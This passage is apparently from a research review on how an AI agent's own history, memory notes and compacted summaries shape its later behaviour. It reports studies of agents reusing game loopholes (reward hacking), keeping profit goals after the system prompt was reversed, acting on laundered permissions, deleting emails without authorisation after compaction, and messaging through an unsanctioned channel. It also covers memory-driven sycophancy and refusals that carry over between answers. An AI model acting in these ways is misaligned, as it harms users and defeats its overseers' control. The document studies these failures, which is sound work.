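In the main comparison, 23 models received the context of one session with 9,643 agent steps. On five coding-related questions, 17 of them had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none (−0.05). Factual questions, such as the capital of France, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested. Newer models also vary widely, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 on a subset of the sessions.

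The measured size of the effect depends heavily on which model is the judge. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was about 0.17 with the main judge, but averages from the five judge models ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, with a combined estimate of 0.04. Measures that need no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, do support a real change in style, at least in the session used for the main comparison.

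Small samples caused false alarms here too. In a pilot with five responses, Haiku 4.5 seemed to have a gap of 0.60 after one agent step. With 25 responses, the estimate fell to 0.24, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

The particular events of a session seem to matter little. Sessions with their content shuffled and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the model's style about as much as the original session did. A history swap between two coding sessions would therefore show little difference on average. The shift is much larger when measured against an empty context (0.68) than against meaningless text (0.20), so much of the change from a fresh chat apparently comes from having any long text in context. The sessions also contain an agent's own earlier words and actions, and this experiment doesn't separate their effect from the other text's.

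Ding and colleagues also found that models were worse at following a formatting instruction after real sessions, which is more likely to cause trouble than naming a favourite programming language. They asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Across three sessions, the models followed the instruction 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such drop when tested on formats that specified the exact output.

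When models continued a task from the session, they seemed to choose more accurate tool inputs with the real context than with the same amount of text from an unrelated task. This is probably because the session contained the file paths and error messages they needed. But the evidence is weaker if missing or unreadable tool calls count as failures.

A short reminder largely restored the assistant's usual style, raising Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. However, the reminder stated that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly gives away the expected answer to some of the questions. Putting the same instructions both before the session and just before the question raised the score slightly more, to 2.99. Even reminders about unrelated matters, such as unit conversion, raised it to around 2.

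### Whether drift keeps growing

In the coding sessions, these shifts mostly appeared early rather than growing as the session went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step. Across the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. Compaction, which replaces old text with a summary, changed the gap by only −0.03 on average, so it didn't reliably restore the original style.

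Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose a general account of how drift can level off. They compare a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, after both have received the same conversation. At turn t, the test model gives each possible next token y a probability q_t(y), and the reference model gives it p_t(y). Their measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

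D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) log( q_t(y) / p_t(y) ).

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and, unlike total variation distance, has no upper limit. They then describe how it changes from turn to turn:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g is the systematic tendency to move towards or away from the reference, η_t is bounded random variation, and δ_t is the effect of any reminder. An equilibrium is a level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fit a straight line, a + bD_t, to the change at each turn. If b is negative, D_t tends to move towards the equilibrium, −a/b.

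With a = 4 and b = −0.25, for example, the equilibrium is 16. On average, a divergence of 20 falls by 1 at the next turn, and a divergence of 12 rises by 1. Reminders that subtract 0.5 from the divergence at every turn would lower the equilibrium to 14.

Dongre and colleagues tested this account on three models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one task, a model had to write in a formal style with exactly three bullet points while the user increasingly asked for something more conversational. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated within a limited range instead of growing steadily. Reminders of the customer's goal lowered the estimated equilibrium divergence for LLaMA-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, although divergence sometimes rose again later.

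These results show that drift need not grow, but they are weaker evidence that something pulls a model back. If D_t were 17 plus independent noise at each turn, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1, even though nothing was correcting the model. The equilibrium may mostly reflect how much a Llama model differs from GPT-4.1 at any point in a conversation. The first task also lasted only eight turns, far fewer than in a long coding session.

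Another limitation is that GPT-4.1, the reference model, reads the same conversation as the test model. If a political book moved both models from one answer to the opposite one by the same amount, D_t would stay at zero. D_t can therefore remain stable even when what a model has read changes its answers, which is the kind of change Geng and colleagues looked for.

The studies' results may also differ because of what the added text contributes. More of the same coding session mostly repeats a style the model has already picked up, while each further chapter of a conservative book can add new arguments in the same direction. That would explain why the change in style levelled off early while the effect of the conservative texts kept growing up to 80,000 tokens. A safety test run after a few turns could detect a shift that levels off early but would underestimate one that keeps growing over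 a long conversation.

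## How a language model agent's record of past actions shapes its next ones

A language model agent's context window includes a record of its own earlier actions. Unlike a book placed in the context, this record grows as the agent acts. If an action makes similar actions more likely, each of those adds more text of the same kind, so a small early difference can grow without further outside influence.

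A language model agent can be expected to continue its past behavior partly because language models first learn to predict recorded text, in which people mostly carry on as they began. Driving models trained to imitate people learn to repeat their last action for the same reason. The agent's earlier turns can also serve as examples for in-context learning.

An agent's actions have to depend partly on its record. It needs to know which files it has already changed and which commands have failed twice, so that it doesn't repeat those commands. Those facts belong in φ. A general tendency to keep refusing requests or cutting corners only because the agent has done so before usually doesn't belong there.

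### The feedback loop as an urn

Suppose an agent decides in each round whether to cooperate with a partner, and its chance of cooperating next is

(1 + past cooperations) / (2 + past rounds).

The rule describes an urn that starts with one white ball and one black ball. The agent draws a ball, cooperates if it is white, and returns it with another of the same colour. This is only an illustration of feedback, not a model of any experiment described below. Here are the first rounds for two agents that follow the same rule:

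| Round | Agent A's chance of cooperating | Agent A's action | Agent B's chance of cooperating | Agent B's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | cooperates | 1/2 | defects |
| 2 | 2/3 | cooperates | 1/3 | defects |
| 3 | 3/4 | defects | 1/4 | cooperates |
| 4 | 3/5 | cooperates | 2/5 | defects |
| 5 | 2/3 | | 1/3 | |

By round 5, A is twice as likely to cooperate as B, although the difference is due only to luck. Later rounds matter less, because after n rounds one more action changes the chance of cooperating by less than 1/(n + 3). Each agent therefore settles at its own rate of cooperation, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. After 100 rounds, every total from 0 to 100 cooperations is equally likely, so about 21% of agents have cooperated at least 80 times. If the agents tossed a fair coin in each round instead, fewer than one in a billion would cooperate that often.

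Now suppose the agent can see only the last k rounds and applies the same rule to those. Its chance of cooperating stays between 1/(k + 2) and (k + 1)/(k + 2). If it has defected in every round it can see, it cooperates with probability 1/4 when k is 2 and 1/82 when k is 80. A longer memory therefore makes the agent repeat the same action for longer. It doesn't lower cooperation on average, because the rule treats cooperation and defection alike. Cooperation would fall as memory grows only if defections had more influence than cooperations.

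The urn also shows why feedback is hard to detect. Imagine a second group of agents that have no memory. Each has a fixed rate of cooperation, drawn at random between 0 and 1 before the first round. The probability of any particular sequence with c cooperations in n rounds is

c! (n − c)! / (n + 1)!

in both groups, so no amount of watching can tell them apart. In both, an agent that cooperated in the last round is more likely to cooperate in the next. The groups differ only if somebody edits the record, since that changes what the urn agents do next and has no effect on the others.

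### Repeated games with longer memories

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the record was visible to language model agents. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds in four games where each player gains in the short run by not cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperating players get 200 points each and two defecting players get 100 each. If only one defects, that player gets 300 and the other gets nothing. The Trust Game is similar, but its payoffs differ between the two players. The Traveler's Dilemma rewards the player who makes the lower of two claims, and in the Public Goods Game three players decide whether to pay into a shared pool.

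According to the prompt, another round would follow with probability 0.99, and the agents should maximise their long-run total. Two players who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma then expect 200/0.01 = 20,000 points each. A player who defects, and whose partner then defects forever, expects 300 + 0.99 × 100/0.01 = 10,200. Both players therefore lose a lot if they get stuck in mutual defection.

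The researchers tested seven models with nine history lengths, from 0 to 80 past rounds, and ran each combination three times. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for five of the 28 model-game pairs.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
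| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations as declining, with cooperation 3 to 85 percentage points lower when agents saw 80 rounds of history than when they saw two. In the other ten, cooperation stayed above 90% at every history length from two rounds up. The model alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in one game and hardly ever in another. A little memory generally helped, because an agent with no history can't respond to its partner.

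The runs only partly resemble the urn. For Llama-4-Scout in the Public Goods Game, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.2 points with two rounds of history to 24.0 with 80 rounds, as if small early differences had grown. But GPT-OSS-20B's runs of the same game all ended close to 5% cooperation, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so something pushed them all in the same direction. These standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from three runs.

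Retaliation is an obvious candidate, and it can be sensible play. Once a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma has settled on defecting, a player who cooperates gets nothing in that round instead of 100 points. The partner's past moves are good evidence of its next one, so designers would normally include them in φ. An agent that defects after 80 rounds of defection may be doing what its designers want, even though the pair does badly. These games show that a longer record can change behaviour a great deal, but not that the change is always a fault.

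Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the fault by pairing an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, so that both responded to the same events. In the Trust Game, the agent with the short memory cooperated more often for all five models tested, by 10 to 28 points. However, that agent always had the same role, and the roles have different payoffs, which may explain some of the gap.

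### What the follow-up experiments isolate

The length of a record and its content usually change together. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues showed agents 80 rounds of the Trust Game but replaced the oldest ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The next table compares results for an unedited record, a record in which only the last two rounds were real, and a record containing just two real rounds.

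| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

The prompt covered as many rounds as before, so length alone can't explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with no older rounds. A long record seems to strengthen whichever pattern it contains, as in the urn. The effect faded as the researchers kept more real rounds, and with 40 real rounds Llama-4-Scout was back to 11.6%.

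Intervening on the record provides evidence that watching the games could not, but this intervention changed both players' moves at once. An agent might cooperate because the record shows a trustworthy partner or because it shows the agent itself cooperating. Only the second would be the feedback loop described at the start.

The second experiment tested whether reasoning about future rewards protects against the decline. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of such reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds in its context, the model's cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in three games that the training didn't include, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma and from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game.

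Liu and colleagues selected the training examples by their reasoning rather than their final action, but 98% of the examples that passed the filter ended in cooperation. The model may simply have learned to cooperate. It can't have learned only to repeat an action label, because the cooperative choice in the Traveler's Dilemma has a different label. A control model trained on cooperative choices with other kinds of reasoning would show how much the forward-looking reasoning contributes.

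In the third experiment, the agents gave their action without reasoning first. The paper highlights the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation the most, such as the Trust Game for Llama-3.3-70B, where cooperation with 80 rounds in view was 100% without reasoning and 6.9% with it. The average effect across all 28 combinations, calculated from the study's results, is smaller. Going from two rounds to 80 lowered cooperation from 77% to 50% with reasoning and from 75% to 60% without it. Reasoning therefore seems to increase the decline but not to be its only cause.

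GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma when told not to reason. OpenAI trained this model to reason before it answers, so it may have done so despite the instruction. Llama-4-Scout is a better counterexample because it has no such training and still fell from 42.7% to 10.2% in the Trust Game.

The evidence on why cooperation fails is less clear. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a loss of forward-looking intent "rather than rising paranoia". Their word counts support this. As history grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's use of suspicious words, such as "betray" and "risk", fell from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand, while its use of cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3. Yet they also report a rising "paranoia ratio", the share of suspicious words among both kinds, and describe agents with long memories as "grudge-holders". The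 ratio rises mainly because cooperative words become rarer. An agent that has stopped cooperating will also write less about cooperation, so the drop in cooperative words may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

All seven models are open ones from 2025 or earlier, and several are small. Newer closed models may play differently.

### Carry-over of refusals and mistakes

The same question arises in ordinary conversation: does a model that has just refused a request become more likely to refuse the next one? Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked for carry-over of refusals, factual errors and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). They simulated 100 conversations for each combination of model and test set, labelled every answer by whether the behaviour was present, and counted how often it persisted. Their measure is

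S = P(present | present in the last answer) + P(absent | absent in the last answer).

S is 1 plus the increase in the chance of a behaviour when the last response showed it, compared with when it didn't. It is 1 if the last response makes no difference and 2 if the behaviour never changes. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after refusing and 33% of the time after answering, a difference of 57 percentage points, so S is 1.57.

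Much of this persistence may come from the order of the questions, which the researchers arranged so that each resembled the one before. Suppose a model always refuses questions about weapons and always answers questions about tax. If the questions are grouped by topic, a refusal will nearly always follow a refusal, even if the model ignores its own record. This is the same problem as with the two groups of agents, except that topics replace fixed rates. When the researchers shuffled the questions, carry-over largely disappeared. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation, but a model with fixed habits for each topic would produce the same result.

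A better test holds the question fixed and compares conversations where the previous answer showed the behaviour with conversations where it didn't. Simhi and colleagues ran this test on one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Behaviour and test set | S with similar questions in a row, three models | S with the question held fixed, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
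| Sycophancy, user doubts a correct answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Factual errors, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Factual errors, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |

All six sums stay above 1, which suggests that some carry-over is real, but for refusals the difference shrinks from nearly 60 points to between 5 and 17. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers one model and a smaller pool of questions. In this test, the researchers also compared conversations in which the previous answers happened to differ, instead of editing those answers, so the conversations may have differed in other ways too.

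Two closed models gave similar results for factual errors and sycophancy, with S between 1.02 and 1.23 for GPT-5 and between 0.99 and 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. The labels came from lists of phrases and differed from a manual check in 6.5% of cases. The refusal list includes phrases as broad as "do not", so a cautious answer could count as a refusal.

Simhi and colleagues also looked inside the three open models. While a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a direction in space. They took the list at the first word of each answer and averaged it separately over answers with and without the behaviour. If u and v are the two averages, the angle θ between them follows from

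cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The angles were 34° to 67° for refusal, 15° to 28° for sycophancy and 6° to 14° for factual errors. Across the 18 combinations of model and test set, larger angles were associated with larger S (rank correlation 0.78). When a model changed its behaviour between answers, its internal state turned through only about 77% of the angle on average. The researchers call this a geometric trap, in which the distance between two states makes it hard for a model to leave the one it is in.

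Their own shuffling experiment counts against that reading, because carry-over largely disappeared when the questions were in random order, even though the angles stayed about the same. A wide angle therefore isn't enough to make a model repeat its earlier behaviour. It may only reflect how differently the two kinds of answer begin, since refusals tend to open with an apology while wrong answers open much like right ones. Answers given when the model changes its behaviour may also be borderline cases, which would explain why their internal states fall between the two averages.

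### Taking over a record that has drifted

An agent can also inherit a record that another model wrote. This happens when a developer switches models during a long task, or when one agent hands work to another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested it with a simulated investment fund from earlier work by Arike and colleagues. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and no investment serves both goals. Emails and news articles then press the agent towards the other goal. With B for the amounts of money, the drift at each step is

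½ − ½ × (B_right goal − B_other goal) / B_total.

Drift is the share of a fully invested fund's money that is in the wrong stocks. Uninvested money counts as half wrong, so an agent with 60% in the right stocks and the rest uninvested has a drift of 0.2.

The researchers compared an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with models from 2025: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the last two with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it acts. They ran most of the trading tests ten times.

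| Condition in the trading simulation | Newer models that drifted |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of direct pressure | None, apart from small fluctuations |
| Taking over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps | All except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, to differing degrees |
| Planned change of goal after 32 steps, on the model's own record | Mainly Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
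| Taking over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the same change | All except GPT-5.1 |
| Goal in the system prompt reversed after 15 steps, on the model's own record | Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking |

Resistance to direct pressure was therefore a poor predictor of behavior in the other conditions. In the first takeover test, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift they inherited. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. All the takeovers in that test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different record might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

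A new model inherits the fund's shares along with the text. After the change of goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. The metric counts this as drift, although a passive investor would do the same whatever the record contained. To separate the effect of the shares from that of the text, a model would have to start with the same portfolio and an empty context. Part of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve the goal.

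The reversal test gives better evidence that an agent's own record can override its instructions. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the original system prompt to make lower emissions the goal, without adding a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A few unsold shares don't explain the failures, because models in this test nearly always followed one goal or the other completely. The pressure in the second phase favoured profit, but neither model had yielded to pressure alone. Comparing this test with the takeover tests doesn't show whether a model follows its own record more readily than another model's, because the tests also differ in several other ways.

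Claude's thinking version did switch goals, so reasoning seems to have weakened the influence of past actions here. In the games of Liu and colleagues, reasoning strengthened that influence. One possible explanation is that the trading agent can reread a written instruction that settles what it should do, whereas a player in a repeated game has little to reason about except what both sides have done.

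A model's general obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain the pattern. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, both GPT models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet was swayed by its record more than most models were. The Gemini models usually followed the user, yet had no trouble with the reversal.

The effect was much weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent ordered patients in an emergency room. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. After a change of goal, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Direct pressure, however, had more effect than in the trading simulation, with some drift in the standard Gemini and in Claude's thinking version. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion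 than managing a portfolio. The values at stake may matter too, because the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first, which many people would consider better.

### Exploiting a loophole again

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and had the software record each use, so they didn't need a judge model. In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, in a row with the full record of earlier games in context. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did this 20 times. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the loophole in this setting.

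The three models often played several games before they first exploited the loophole. Roth and colleagues report that a model then "almost certainly" did so again, and they call the behaviour "addictive". The rate after a first exploit was well above the overall rate. In the benchmark's main test, which had a wider set of games and only three per run, the same models used this type of loophole at least once in 23.6%, 1.8% and 7.2% of runs respectively.

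The word "addictive" overstates the evidence, because an agent that has used a loophole also knows where it is. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding the loophole in each game and uses it in every game from then on. About 65% of ten-game runs will then contain at least one exploit, and the exploit rate after the first will be 100%, even if past cheating affects the agent only through that knowledge. Runs may also differ in their tendency to exploit from the start, like the agents with fixed rates.

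The behaviour is still unintended history-dependence if the designers don't want earlier games to affect how the agent plays later ones, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent repeats the exploit because it knows about the loophole, it will continue for as long as the context reveals the loophole, and deleting every sign of its past use won't stop it. If the agent is continuing its own pattern, deleting those signs should help. To distinguish these causes, one could give some agents a record that reveals the loophole without showing anyone using it, and others a record in which the agent has already used it. Either way, a test that starts each game with an empty context would miss most of the repeat exploits.

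## How notes, summaries and traces in the environment carry history forward

Clearing an agent's context window deletes the record of its earlier actions, but not what the agent has written down elsewhere. Many assistants save facts about their users between conversations, and compaction leaves a coding agent with a summary of its earlier work. Agents also leave traces in the files and environments they work in. Any of these can carry information from the past into a session that otherwise starts fresh.

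### The write-and-read loop

Call the stored memory m. During episode t, which may be a single step or a whole conversation, the agent chooses its actions from what it observes and from m_t. An update rule U then writes a new memory from the old one and the episode e_t:

action probabilities: π(a | o, m_t)
new memory: m_{t+1} = U(m_t, e_t)

Clearing the context removes e_t but leaves m_{t+1}. Two copies of an agent with the same weights but different notes can therefore respond differently to the same first message in a new conversation.

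*The act of remembering* studies agents that choose what to write to memory as well as what to do, and proves that the environment and the memory together form a larger partially observed environment. To the agent, a notebook is part of the world, and anything else in the world that the agent can change and later observe can also serve as memory.

Suppose a warehouse robot reacts only to its current camera image. On Monday it pushes a crate out of an aisle, and on Friday it takes that aisle because the image shows a gap. Its route on Friday depends on what it did on Monday, even though it has no memory. If φ is the whole image, this dependence isn't a fault, because the gap is part of φ. It is a fault if the designers want the route to depend only on the delivery address and the floor plan.

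Designers may not know about every channel that carries history forward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned shared channel. This amounted to a memory that their designers had not specified.

### What trained agents learned to write down

The main example in *The act of remembering* is a small grid in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a cookie. A hidden force makes the "up" action move the agent down 90% of the time, until the agent presses a button. Nothing on the screen shows whether the force is on, so the agent needs one bit of memory to record whether it has pressed the button.

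Agents that could set one bit freely didn't learn to solve the task reliably. Such an agent can write "the force is off" before pressing the button, then act as if it had pressed it. The researchers compared this one-bit memory with three others that record only events that actually happened.

| Memory | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Bk | k bits that the agent sets as it likes |
| Kk | The last k observations |
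| Ok | k observations that the agent chose to keep |
| OAk | The same, with the action the agent took each time |

On the grid, agents that chose which observation to keep did better than agents with one free bit or only the previous observation. In a set of hallway tasks, agents that kept six observations of their choice succeeded, while agents with an LSTM, a common recurrent network, did no better than random.

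Keeping only real events prevents invented memories, but an agent can still misread a true one. In another task, every screen looks the same, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. It can keep one past action in memory. Under the best policy, the agent takes a stored 2 to mean that it has done both 1 and 2, and does 3 next. But an agent that wrongly starts with 2 also stores a 2, so under the same policy it does 3 next without having done 1.

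The 2 stored in memory is accurate, but it leaves out what came before. Q-learning estimates the value of starting with 2 from the value of having 2 in memory, which gives γ × 1 = γ. The correct start is worth γ², because the reward comes two steps later. Since γ is below 1, the wrong start looks better. In training, the agent kept switching between the best policy and one that earned no reward.

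Developers have since applied the same idea to language models, which write their memories as text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including MemAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to maintain a fixed-length memory while it reads. If the reward covers only the task, training encourages the model to record what the task needs, but not restrictions that the reward doesn't check.

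### How a single permission becomes a standing rule

On Monday, a user tells her assistant that she'll be in meetings all day, so it should just put the Lisbon flight on her card. The permission covers one purchase on one day. It can then change in three steps:

1. Writing. The assistant saves the note "User lets me pay by card without asking." The flight, the date and the reason are gone, and a single consent now reads like a habit.
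2. Retrieval. Two weeks later she asks for help with a hotel in Porto. The assistant searches its notes for text similar to the request and finds this one. It misses a newer note, "Check with me about anything over €200", because that mentions neither travel nor cards. The old note enters the context with no sign of its age, so the model may give it the weight of a current instruction.
3. Compaction. The hotel search fills the context, and the summary that replaces it says "Payment: pre-approved." The assistant books a non-refundable room.

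In another history, she bought the Lisbon ticket herself. The permission had lapsed, so both histories have the same φ when she asks about the hotel, but only one of them leads the assistant to book a room without asking.

Research on this kind of error is recent. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with what an agent has permission to do. It describes ways to grant and check permissions but almost no ways to make them expire. An agent can also use a permission beyond its original scope within a single task. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a simulated patient let an agent contact a primary care office, and the agent then cited that consent when dealing with a wheelchair clinic.

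### False permissions in an agent's memory

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured how often such errors arise without an attacker. One model, the writer, turns an organisation's messages into a memory. A second model, the executor, receives a request and the memory but not the messages. A hidden program works out which requests the organisation had authorised.

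In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing database that has no authority to grant permissions lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copies that description into the permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

The researchers tested seven writers and two executors on procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Some writers read the whole history at once. Others updated their memory one block of messages at a time and saw only their previous memory and the new block.

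| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, block by block | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, block by block | 27.7% | 94.5% |

The events were the same in every row, so the repeated updating caused most of the errors. Repeating outdated information also increased errors. In generated procurement histories, writers created false permissions for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when no later message repeated a superseded permission, and for 17.5% when two did. With four repetitions the rate was 13.4%, so the effect didn't keep growing.

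When the structured memory contained a false permission, executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, executors took the same actions in 1 of 390 trials. This is strong evidence that the memory caused the actions. The 99% figure is weaker evidence of how gullible agents are, because the researchers chose executors that followed a correct memory perfectly and gave them no other evidence about the case. The histories were synthetic and deliberately challenging, so the error rates aren't estimates for ordinary use.

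### Notes about users

An agent that saves a user's opinion in its notes can also come to treat it as fact. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two personal-agent programs, with 1,600 tasks for each pairing of model and program. A user makes a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe everything except the agent's notes and ask three neutral questions in a new chat. In one task, the user insists that discarding possessions is never right. The agent saves this as a preference and later, when writing a decluttering guide for other people, recommends keeping everything.

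Answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap could arise because some claims are both easier to accept and more likely to be saved. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task, and 25.3 when they compared runs of the same model and program.

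An intervention on one model, MiniMax-M3, gives more direct evidence. In one program, a strong instruction not to save the claim lowered the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. At the average gap of 32.5 points, the drop in saving would explain only about 3 points of the 6-point drop in the failure rate. The instruction may also have changed the notes the agent still wrote, since fewer of them overstated the claim.

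In 38.8% of runs across the study, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a settled fact, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. Saved claims also affected the second chat when it moved to a different domain, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without.

The latest models in four families failed less often than their predecessors, with failure rates of 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without, compared with 75.9% and 47.3%. Mao and colleagues stress that a saved claim now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4 instead of 1.6. But the gap between the two conditions fell from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points, so the larger ratio mostly reflects the lower failure rate without a saved claim.

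Results from real users are more mixed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and gave models a memory profile of each person. With these profiles, excessive agreement in personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, relative to answers with no context. The profiles produced no significant change in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

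These figures are a better guide to everyday use than those in *PersistBench* (2026), because Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues built that test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. Across 18 models, *PersistBench* reports median failure rates of 53% for memories that intrude on unrelated subjects and 97% for memories that make a model defer to the user's beliefs.

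### What summaries leave out

Cerruti and colleagues report that in February 2026, compaction caused an email agent to lose its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages it had only been asked to review.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, they replaced it with a summary and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards.

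The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This comparison isolates the effect of the missing instruction better than comparing behavior before and after compaction, because the agent had also moved further into the task by then. The remaining 13 suggest that losing the instruction wasn't the only problem. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

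In a wider test, the summarisers kept only 17% of such instructions on average. In most of these tests, the instruction appeared once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, some of it joined together from unrelated conversations. When the text was 10,000 tokens long, the summarisers kept about 90% of the instructions on one dataset.

Newer models in a real coding harness also lose instructions. Salle and colleagues studied agents that had to rebuild a program and were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or derive their code from the reference version. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. An agent may still comply with a missing rule, since it may not be inclined to cheat.

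Task scores barely changed with how often the models compacted, for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to test. The agents could recover their progress from their files, which made the environment a second memory, but the rules existed only in the context. A similar imbalance appeared in real user sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

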